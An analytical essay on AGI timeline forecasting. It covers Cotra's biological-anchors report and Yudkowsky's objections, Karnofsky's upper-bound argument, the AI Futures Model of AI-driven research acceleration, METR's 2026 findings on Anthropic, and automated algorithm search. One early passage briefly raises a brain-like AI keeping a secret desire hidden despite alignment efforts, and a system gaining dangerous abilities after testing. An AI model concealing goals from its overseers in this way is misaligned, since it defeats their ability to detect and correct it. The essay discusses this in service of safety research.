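Christiano also expected much of the work to transfer, because any future AGI would probably use many of the same techniques, and existing alignment proposals depended little on details such as the network's architecture. He argued that even in the worst case, where each design needs a completely different solution, not knowing the design slows research only by a limited factor. If the most likely design has probability *p* and researchers work only on that one, knowing the design in advance would speed them up by a factor of at most 1/*p*. That limit is about 1.5 at Greenblatt's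 65%, and 20 for someone who gives the most likely design only 5%.

Byrnes is much more pessimistic about how well current safety work would transfer. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he gives several examples:

- Governments could keep watch on giant data centres, but tens of thousands of groups would have enough chips to train the new kind of system.
- Developers could ask AI of the new kind to help with alignment, but by the time it was good enough to help, it could easily invent superintelligence.
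- Testers could measure what a system is able to do, but one that keeps learning might acquire a dangerous ability after the test.

The first two problems come from Byrnes's belief that the new approach will need little compute and improve very suddenly. If weaker versions that need more compute come first, as Greenblatt expects, both kinds of safety work would remain useful for longer. The third problem depends on how the system learns and would apply equally to an LLM with continual learning. Greenblatt says most of his own work assumes only that developers can train the AI and that progress is relatively slow, so it should remain useful if the architecture changes, but might not if capabilities jump suddenly.

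Some researchers claim more broadly that aligning a system by directly adjusting its internal workings should work for many designs besides LLMs. A critic counters that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain's own learning doesn't necessarily erase it. A brain-like AI might also be able to keep such a desire.

Byrnes wants researchers to work out alignment methods and procedures for testing AI in isolation before the new approach looks important, because he expects them to have little time afterwards. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety, alignment and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Even with the extra weight on early AGI, about 14% of the value in the invented example is in cases where only a new approach has succeeded, so the example would support moving a modest number of those people to other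 kinds of AI.

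## Whether compute-based forecasts survive a change of method

AGI forecasters usually start with compute because it is the input they can measure best. The best-known compute-based forecast is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Its median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2050. Cotra calculated that date from the neural networks of 2020, so a different kind of AI might make the calculation useless.

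### From Moravec to Cotra

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early compute-based forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that the whole brain does about 10¹³ operations a second, extrapolating from the retina, the part whose calculations scientists understood best. Supercomputers seemed likely to reach that speed by 2010, so he expected human-level AI at about the same time. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* acknowledges that he was almost exactly right about the supercomputers, which reached that speed in 2008.

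Moravec had counted the compute needed to run a mind but not the far larger amount needed to train a modern neural network. By 2020 a Japanese supercomputer could do 10¹⁷ operations a second, ten times what Cotra thought a human-level AI would use while running. Training that AI on the same machine would have taken about 300,000 years, even on a low estimate.

He had little reason to consider training compute in 1988, when most AI programs had no separate training phase. A programmer wrote a chess program, for example, and ran it. Training compute, which made his forecast wrong, became important only after the field changed its methods.

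Cotra's report includes the cost of training. In a slightly simplified form, its main formula is

training compute = *F* × *H* × *n*.

*F* is the number of FLOP the model does per second of its own experience. *H* is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell how well the model did. *n* is the number of such periods the model must be trained on, which rises with the number of parameters.

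*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) sets *F* at about 10¹⁶, ten times its central estimate for the brain, to allow for the crudeness of 2020 designs. Judging by the networks that existed then, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, but one that learns to run a company might wait years to find out whether a decision was good. If *n* is 10¹⁵, for example, training requires 10³¹ FLOP with a one-second horizon and 10³⁸ with a four-month horizon. Her medians covered about the same range.

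She also considered three other ways to guess the requirement. One is the computation a human brain does while growing up. Another is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since they first evolved. The third assumes that an AI needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but has to learn over long horizons. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives rounded figures for all six hypotheses:

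| Hypothesis | Training requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that 2020 methods would need even more compute or could never work.

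The rest of the report estimates when somebody could afford the training run. Cotra began with the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown had measured in image recognition, but assumed that progress on human-level AI would be slower because the problem was newer. She expected the compute requirement to halve every two to three years. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years afterwards, up to about 1% of a country's GDP.

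The next table applies these rates to a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, with the requirement halving every 2.5 years.

| Year | Requirement (FLOP) | Cost of meeting it | Largest training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10³³ | $10 quadrillion | about $1 million |
| 2030 | 6 × 10³¹ | $39 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | 4 × 10³⁰ | $150 billion | $180 billion |

The budget overtakes the cost just before 2040. Cotra's overall median was later, at 2052, because she also gave weight to much larger requirements and assumed that growth rates would eventually level off. Her forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. The report is over 200 pages long with its appendices, and Epoch AI suspected that it had influenced many AI safety researchers although few had read all of it.

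### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay is a dialogue, partly with an imaginary version of Open Philanthropy. He argues that the amount of compute a brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI will need, because the two use it so differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw that much power.

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander quotes a good answer to the comparison with watts from Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time. Karnofsky said he would have been interested in a forecast based on power if AI had steadily improved as it used more power and nobody had a better measure. AI does steadily improve with compute, which is a reason to treat compute as relevant. But people can observe that relationship only for existing methods.

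Yudkowsky also argues that AGI may come from a method nobody has yet. If AGI arrives in 2040, he expects its makers to get there "via some route that you don't know how to take". They might use a known route if it arrives in 2025, but then a forecast of 2050 would be wrong anyway. The compute requirement depends on knowledge that researchers still lack, so even a careful estimate for a known method may be a poor guide to the compute that the successful method needs.

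Cotra's forecast does include algorithmic progress, and Yudkowsky imagines Open Philanthropy asking whether that covers new routes to AGI. He replies that the assumed rate of progress gives absurd results when applied to the past. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, a network built only with pre-transformer methods should have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. Methods from 2006 should have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

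Later measurements support him on the first example. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the transformer to GPT-2's scale suggests a gap of several hundredfold or more. The extrapolation is long, but a twofold estimate is clearly much too low.

Computer chess shows how a slow, steady rate of algorithmic progress can be accurate but misleading. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, commissioned a comparison between the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship and one from about twenty years later. The newer program could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, so the compute required had halved roughly every three and a half years. But Christiano added that the old algorithms basically can't reach the modern standard, however much compute they get. AGI forecasters need to estimate the compute for something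 no program has yet done, and the halving rate only covers a level of play that programs had already reached.

Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, also defended compute-based forecasts, arguing that new paradigms mostly appear once researchers have enough compute to experiment with them. Mark Xu, another participant in the discussion, suggested that every algorithm uses extra compute well only within a certain range, and that better algorithms mainly extend that range. If they are right, a forecaster doesn't need to know the next method, because it will appear once there is enough compute and will continue the existing trend.

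AlexNet fits this account well, since deep learning took off soon after researchers had cheap GPUs. The powerful, compact algorithm that Byrnes expects would be a counterexample, because people have for years had enough compute to run it and haven't found it. The account also requires very different algorithms to lie on one smooth curve, and Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, saw no reason to expect this.

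### The soft upper bound

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees that nobody will build transformative AI exactly as the Biological Anchors report describes. He still thinks the report is useful because it gives a soft upper bound on timelines. If one expensive route to AGI will be affordable by a certain date, AGI is likely by then, and discovering a cheaper route could only bring it sooner.

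If the expensive route takes until year *T*₁ and the alternatives take until *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on, AGI arrives at

min(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, …).

AGI arrives when the first route to it succeeds, so adding another route can't make it arrive later. The possibility of unknown methods is therefore a reason to think the compute-based forecast errs on the late side.

Yudkowsky replied that *T*₁ is a bound only if the expensive route works at all. If it doesn't, *T*₁ is infinite, and the forecast depends entirely on the other routes. He thought a much larger GPT would "probably" stop improving long before it reached human intelligence, while Karnofsky thought a design not far from GPT was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it.

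Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the expensive route will be affordable by 2060 if it works, and a 20% chance that something else will produce AGI by then, independently of the first route. If the forecaster is 90% sure that the expensive route works, the chance of AGI by 2060 is

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.2), or about 78%.

If the forecaster is only 30% sure, it falls to 39%. The bound is therefore only as reliable as the case for the compute-intensive route, and estimating how much compute that route requires doesn't strengthen that case.

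That problem is smaller for the evolution hypothesis, because evolution did produce intelligence once. Yudkowsky dismissed an earlier estimate of this kind, 10⁴³ operations, as ridiculously large, but an overestimate can still be a valid upper bound. It gives a late date, because in the report a project could afford that much compute only towards the end of the century. An AI project would also need a substitute for the natural world in which animals evolved, which compute alone wouldn't supply.

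Yudkowsky calls Cotra's dates too late but denies that they are an upper bound. When his imaginary opponent asks him to choose, he concedes that there is "some justice" in the objection and separates the two claims. He thinks the biological calculation provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and he has other reasons to expect it sooner.

Karnofsky used the bound to support three probabilities for transformative AI: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He also said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%. The upper bound can't justify that remark, because it doesn't limit how much sooner AGI might arrive. This part of his essay has become the least plausible, since Lifland and colleagues now think AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

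### How both sides did

Before GPT-4 existed, Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT, trained in the same way, would level off not far beyond GPT-3 and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better." His prediction, which people can partly check, relied on a guess about how good GPT-4 would be.

He was roughly right about what developers would do. By 2024 they no longer relied on pretraining alone, and GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that OpenAI released in early 2025, impressed people less than the new reasoning models. But he also predicted that the loss itself would level off, and there is little sign that it has. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the scaling laws have mostly held.

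Nobody has yet trained a model with as much compute as Cotra's neural network estimates call for. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2023, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra's lowest median estimate of the compute needed with a neural network is still about 4,000 times higher.

Yudkowsky's essay also gives mixture-of-experts as an example of a modest change that could upset Cotra's calculation, although he didn't expect it to succeed. It did, and leading models now use it widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain at only twofold or threefold, though some measurements at large scale are higher. A twofold or threefold gain equals at most a few years of the progress Cotra had already assumed.

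In July 2020, Cotra's report described how to automate customer service by training a model on a large amount of internet text, fine-tuning it on transcripts of calls, and then improving it by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. OpenAI used much the same sequence for ChatGPT two years later, with ordinary conversations instead of customer calls. Cotra's prediction was successful, but it relied on methods she already knew, so it doesn't help answer Yudkowsky's question about methods she couldn't foresee.

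He had also teased Open Philanthropy with Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always say human-level AI is thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. When Matthew Barnett plotted past predictions and left out dates after 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Forecasters who now expect AGI within a few years no longer fit this pattern.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

The worst error in Cotra's forecast was her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she said was the part of the model she had researched least. She assumed that this progress would make a given amount of compute about 30% more useful each year, whereas Epoch AI's later estimate, which Alexander uses, was 200%.

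Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, so this puts the requirement at about 10³⁵ with 2020 methods. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, closing the gap takes

12 / log₁₀(*g*) years.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 per year, but it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. At the actual rate, the gap between the compute available and the compute AGI is forecast to need would close in about 12 years instead of about 22.

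Alexander's figure of 3.6 for Cotra looks too high, because it would close the gap in 2042, ten years before her median. Her rates for chips, spending and algorithms after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5, which gives a date near 2050. John Crox, whose comparison Alexander relies on, also gives 2.5 for Davidson's original model. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the actual growth of physical compute, so the two figures may have got mixed up.

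| Assumptions | Yearly growth in physical compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute | Gap closes, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2050 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2032 |

Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to the current one. In this simple calculation, that correction removes 14 of the 18 years. Correcting the growth of physical compute alone removes 12, so that mistake mattered nearly as much. Cotra's forecast of spending up to 2025 was quite good, but she assumed that spending growth would then slow, and so far it hasn't.

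*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that the report's growth rates for prices, algorithms and spending were single guesses with no ranges. Cotra called them tentative and invited readers to substitute their own. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the algorithmic forecast depended mainly on one paper about image classifiers. But the report gave the compute requirement a range of seventeen orders of magnitude and each growth rate only a single path, so the requirement looked like the most uncertain input. As a result, the report put the chance of AGI by 2030 below 10%.

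Alexander's 2022 test made the forecast look more robust than it was. He changed several assumptions at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He assumed faster progress in algorithms, but also slower progress in chips and a largest budget one-tenth the size, so the changes partly cancelled out.

The corrected forecast has the same weakness, because the rate of algorithmic progress is still disputed. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, algorithmic progress at Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold a year would close the gap to the required 10³⁵ FLOP in 2036. At MIRI's highest estimate, 60-fold a year, the gap would have closed in 2025. AGI didn't arrive in 2025, so either a catch-up rate like MIRI's is wrong for this purpose or the requirement is higher than 10³⁵ FLOP.

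### Crox's recalculation

Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's work and also allows for AI that speeds up AI research, originally predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy in about 2040. Crox's 2025 update moved the date to about 2030. Using Epoch AI's growth rates accounts for only part of this change, though Alexander attributes all of it to them.

Raising the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year moved the date to late 2034. Crox also cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². He estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's estimates of how much more effective compute it would take to automate the rest. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report gives four orders of magnitude for going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, and Davidson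 allowed two more for going from 1% to 20%. Lowering the requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox's final average of 2030 allows for slower growth in compute and more pessimistic assumptions.

The 2.5% is a judgement, and Crox says it is hard to support with data. His conservative scenario starts from 1%, assumes a wider gap and slower progress, and reaches full automation around 2036. His aggressive scenario starts from 10% and reaches full automation by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

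Measuring the remaining distance from today's systems has an advantage over measuring it from the brain, because people can test today's systems, but it ties the forecast more closely to the present approach. Crox's requirement depends on how well LLMs perform, unlike Cotra's evolution and childhood figures. If LLMs automate the first 20% of research and then stall, his figure for the remaining 80% would be useless for forecasting whatever replaces them.

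### Whether reasoning models were a change of method

Alexander concluded in 2026 that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred. He sees only two sharp accelerations in the history of AI progress. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, well before Cotra's report. Around 2024, developers began letting models do much more computation while answering, and the length of tasks AI could complete began to grow faster. Alexander doesn't think these reasoning models were a big enough change to count as a new paradigm.

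He is right if a new paradigm has to replace the old design, since reasoning models are still pretrained transformers. The move to reasoning models was a much smaller change than the move from hand-written chess programs to neural networks that learn from data.

But Yudkowsky also predicted that future AI would use compute "in a different way", and reasoning models do. Earlier language models used nearly all their compute in training, whereas a reasoning model can also work on one hard question for hours. Alexander discounts the change partly because it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring. That gives Yudkowsky some support, because he had warned that the successful method might depend on quantities missing from Cotra's model.

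The size of the change depends on the test. Extending the earlier trend in compute could not have predicted o3's jump on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Yet *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats AI's "time horizon" as having grown at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. The evaluation group METR defines this measure as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete in about half of attempts. If one rate fits all six years, reasoning models may have continued the trend rather than changed it, as Shulman's account would suggest.

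Alexander also confuses Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model must wait for feedback during training, with METR's, which is how long a task would take a person. He uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's shortest horizon, arguing that AI can already do tasks that take people a few seconds and isn't AGI. But LLMs learn mostly from predicting one fragment of text at a time, and they can now do work that takes people a day or more, which if anything makes the short-horizon hypothesis more plausible.

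The compute framework is hard to falsify because forecasters can describe almost any improvement afterwards as a gain in effective compute. It would therefore seem to survive a new method even if it hadn't helped anyone foresee that method. Yudkowsky expected this too, writing that people in 2040 would find some trend that everything had followed since 2020, but that nobody could say in advance which trend.

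A slowdown in the growth of compute would be a better test of compute-based forecasts. Time horizons and training compute have grown together, so past data can't show how much of the improvement depends on compute. Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Epoch AI found that the most valuable algorithmic advances tended to need a lot of compute to develop and test, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. On that assumption, if growth in compute slows around 2030, AI progress should slow too. If a new method sustained the pace of progress with much less additional compute, forecasts like Cotra's would have missed the most important factor.

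## How AI that does AI research changes the forecasts

If AI can do AI research, the present approach only has to produce AI that is good enough at research to find what the approach lacks, or to find a replacement. Better algorithms would then improve the AI doing the research, which would find the next algorithms sooner. Most forecasters who expect AGI within a few years rely on this feedback loop, and in 2026 outsiders first got good evidence of how strong it is.

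### When the loop speeds up

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes *d* times as much research as the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose also that each doubling produces AI that does research *u* times as fast. Each doubling then takes

*b* = *d*/*u*

times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, five doublings take 17 months when *b* is 0.7, 30 months when it is 1 and 45 months when it is 1.2. In the last case AI is improving AI the whole time and progress still slows down.

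At 0.7, even infinitely many doublings would take only 20 months. Nothing real can double forever, so this is best read as extremely fast progress until it reaches some limit that the formula leaves out.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model applies this reasoning to a leading AI company. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate what AI can do as effective compute grows. In the model, the horizon usually grows faster than exponentially, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The project then guesses which horizon would let AI replace the company's entire coding staff, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder.

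Before the milestone is reached, AI already speeds up research, which raises software efficiency and brings the milestone closer. Besides coding, research needs compute for experiments and research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less as experiments that are already coded wait for chips to run on.

The second stage therefore depends on taste. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all of the company's AI research and whose taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third stage, human researchers no longer matter, and the pace depends on something like *b*. With Eli Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's boost to research take 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of his simulations the doublings get shorter. Growth in compute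 can still sustain progress in the slower cases, so the simulated time from SAR to superintelligence ranges from months to however long it takes to build more data centres.

The results are very sensitive to how the loop is modeled. The previous model, from April 2025, implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Fixing this, along with a bug and some optimistic assumptions about early AI assistance, added about two years to the forecast for automated coding. Including experiment compute added another year.

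The model doesn't represent paradigm shifts separately. It counts a new architecture as part of the growth in software efficiency, which it treats as smooth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, wondered whether to give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope of the time-horizon trend instead. He considered continual learning and data efficiency the most plausible weaknesses of current methods, but doubted that automating AI research requires either. He wrote that once research accelerates, paradigm shifts of that sort "will start to happen soon after". Critics of LLMs, by contrast, think automation can't happen without a new paradigm. Lifland adjusted his forecast by hand for factors the model leaves out, which moved his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032.

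The dates have come closer since:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| Early 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first change mainly to time horizons doubling faster than expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

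*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a simpler method. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The method's weak point is the starting value, because estimates of current uplift differ widely. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4, while a METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably missed the people who gained most.

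By November, all the forecasters expected SAR in 2027. Lifland now thought AI would probably take over all of AI research more than two years before the date he had given in August for coding alone. The biggest reason for the change was a report on Anthropic.

### How much faster research has become

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

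According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks are also mostly made up of tasks with clear answers.

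Still, the result surprised people who follow this closely. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

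They then extrapolated in several ways. A straight-line projection of research taste gave SAR between July and September 2027, Anthropic's own figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much faster they worked gave mid-2028. Keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7 gave February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods start from data about the same company over the same year.

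By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), this involved designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging.

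Both statements can be true. The safety report measured the overall pace of research, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining better models and more frequent releases, with four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. A lab can release models more often without making discoveries faster. He also had a commercial reason to make the achievement sound impressive.

A change of method can also look like a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that two trends best fitted three of its four measures of capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. People developed reasoning training, so that acceleration didn't require automated researchers. The switch to reasoning models doesn't explain METR's result very well, because they already existed for most of METR's comparison period, but METR thought that factors other than AI had influenced the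 early part of the acceleration.

There is better evidence that newer models help researchers more than older ones. In a pilot trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. But this was one task with an easily measured goal, and a company's research includes a lot of other work. IFP's policy review, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, finds good evidence for rapid automation but much less understanding of how far it will accelerate progress.

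### Scarce compute for experiments

AI can supply more researchers, but experiments still need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's twofold figure to show how much the need for chips matters.

If better algorithms normally supply a share *s* of the growth in effective compute, and physical compute keeps growing at its old pace, doubling the overall growth rate requires algorithms to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast as before, which is three times as fast if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. If researchers' work and experiment compute matter equally to algorithmic progress, and only the work has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that factor, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Several months of fast progress have also used up some of the easier ideas, which brings Cotra's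 rough estimate for today to 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal polls, with a figure of 12-fold in October. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers hard to believe. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's version of the formula,

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Making every researcher seven times faster multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Getting the same improvement from compute would take 11 times as many chips. A company whose AI speeds up its researchers this much should therefore prefer to lose 91% of its experiment compute rather than lose the AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade.

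OpenAI asked its researchers roughly this question. The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which in the formula corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast. The total benefit of AI must be larger, because the comparison leaves out what GPT-5.2 contributed, but that model came out in December 2025, near the start of the acceleration that METR measured. The survey is probably a better guide than the polls, because it is easier for people to say that they work ten times faster than to name what they would give up for it.

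*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes part of the acceleration to Anthropic also giving its researchers more chips, and finds that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. The distinction between AI and chips matters for forecasts even if AI deserves credit for prompting Anthropic to buy the extra chips, because a company can make another million copies of an AI researcher in an afternoon but needs years to build another data centre.

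Tadepalli also cited Google's recovery as evidence that AI assistance hasn't been decisive, because Google returned to the front of the field even though its internal models had seemed weaker than its rivals'. In an interview that came out a week later, Kavukcuoglu credited AI assistance with part of that recovery, which weakens Tadepalli's argument.

Researchers can compensate for a shortage of compute by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

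Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model. This raised the chance from 51% to 88% that improvements in research taste alone would make progress accelerate, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because real research uses thousands of chips and seldom has a quick, reliable score. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tested were roughly half as efficient.

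A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. AI models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Such predictions are useful for small adjustments but will probably help least with radically new designs, where there are few past results to predict from.

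### What automated search has found so far

Computers were finding better AI algorithms well before LLMs could do research. In 2019, an automated search found the basic layout of EfficientNet, the network at the end of Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold measurement. But the search chose among building blocks that people had designed, and people then worked out how to enlarge the network.

Some searches have had more freedom. In 2021 Google researchers let an evolutionary search modify the low-level program that defines a transformer. The best design it found, Primer, mainly changed the activation function and added a small convolution to the attention step. At 500 million parameters, Primer needed about a quarter of the compute to train that an older transformer did. In 2023 another search at Google produced Lion, a rule for adjusting a network's weights. Lion reduced the compute needed to train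 some image models by up to a factor of five but helped language models much less.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses LLMs to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also made an important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. Such a small overall gain is typical, because speeding up one component of a big system leaves the others as slow as before.

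| AI-assisted discovery | What it changed | Largest reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Primer, 2021 | Parts of the transformer | 4-fold less training compute |
| Lion, 2023 | The rule for adjusting weights | 5-fold less, on images |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Software for training Gemini | 1% less training time |

These are savings on designs that people had already invented. By comparison, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at several hundredfold. The AI companies may have found more savings since then and kept them secret, especially as Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers.

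### Whether AI researchers can find a successor

The TasteVal study includes the most direct test so far of whether AI models invent new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some only tuned an existing recipe, others combined published components, and a few changed the structure of a component. To count as "invented", a submission needed at least one structural part that didn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 submissions qualified, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

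The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned existing methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified them. The AI results are therefore not strong evidence that AI can only refine what it knows. A week's work on one GPU with a clear score to improve is a poor setting for either humans or AI to invent a new kind of learning.

Zero out of 540 is also compatible with a rate of up to about one in 180. At that rate, a million AI-run experiments a year could produce more than 5,000 inventions. Most would be useless, and finding the good ones would again be limited by the shortage of compute.

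The same study also found that the models' efficiency at reaching the experts' scores doubled every three months, but the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no sign of speeding up. Finding a replacement for the transformer would presumably depend more on surpassing experts than on matching them sooner, so this result is more discouraging for anyone hoping for a successor.

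How much AI labour helps also depends on what kind of successor exists. Suppose advances as big as the transformer arrive at random, once every nine years on average at the old pace of research. The median wait is then 6.2 years. The table shows how this wait changes if AI multiplies researchers' work while experiment compute stays the same. The middle column uses Greenblatt's formula, and the other two use invented labour exponents of 0.2 and 0.9.

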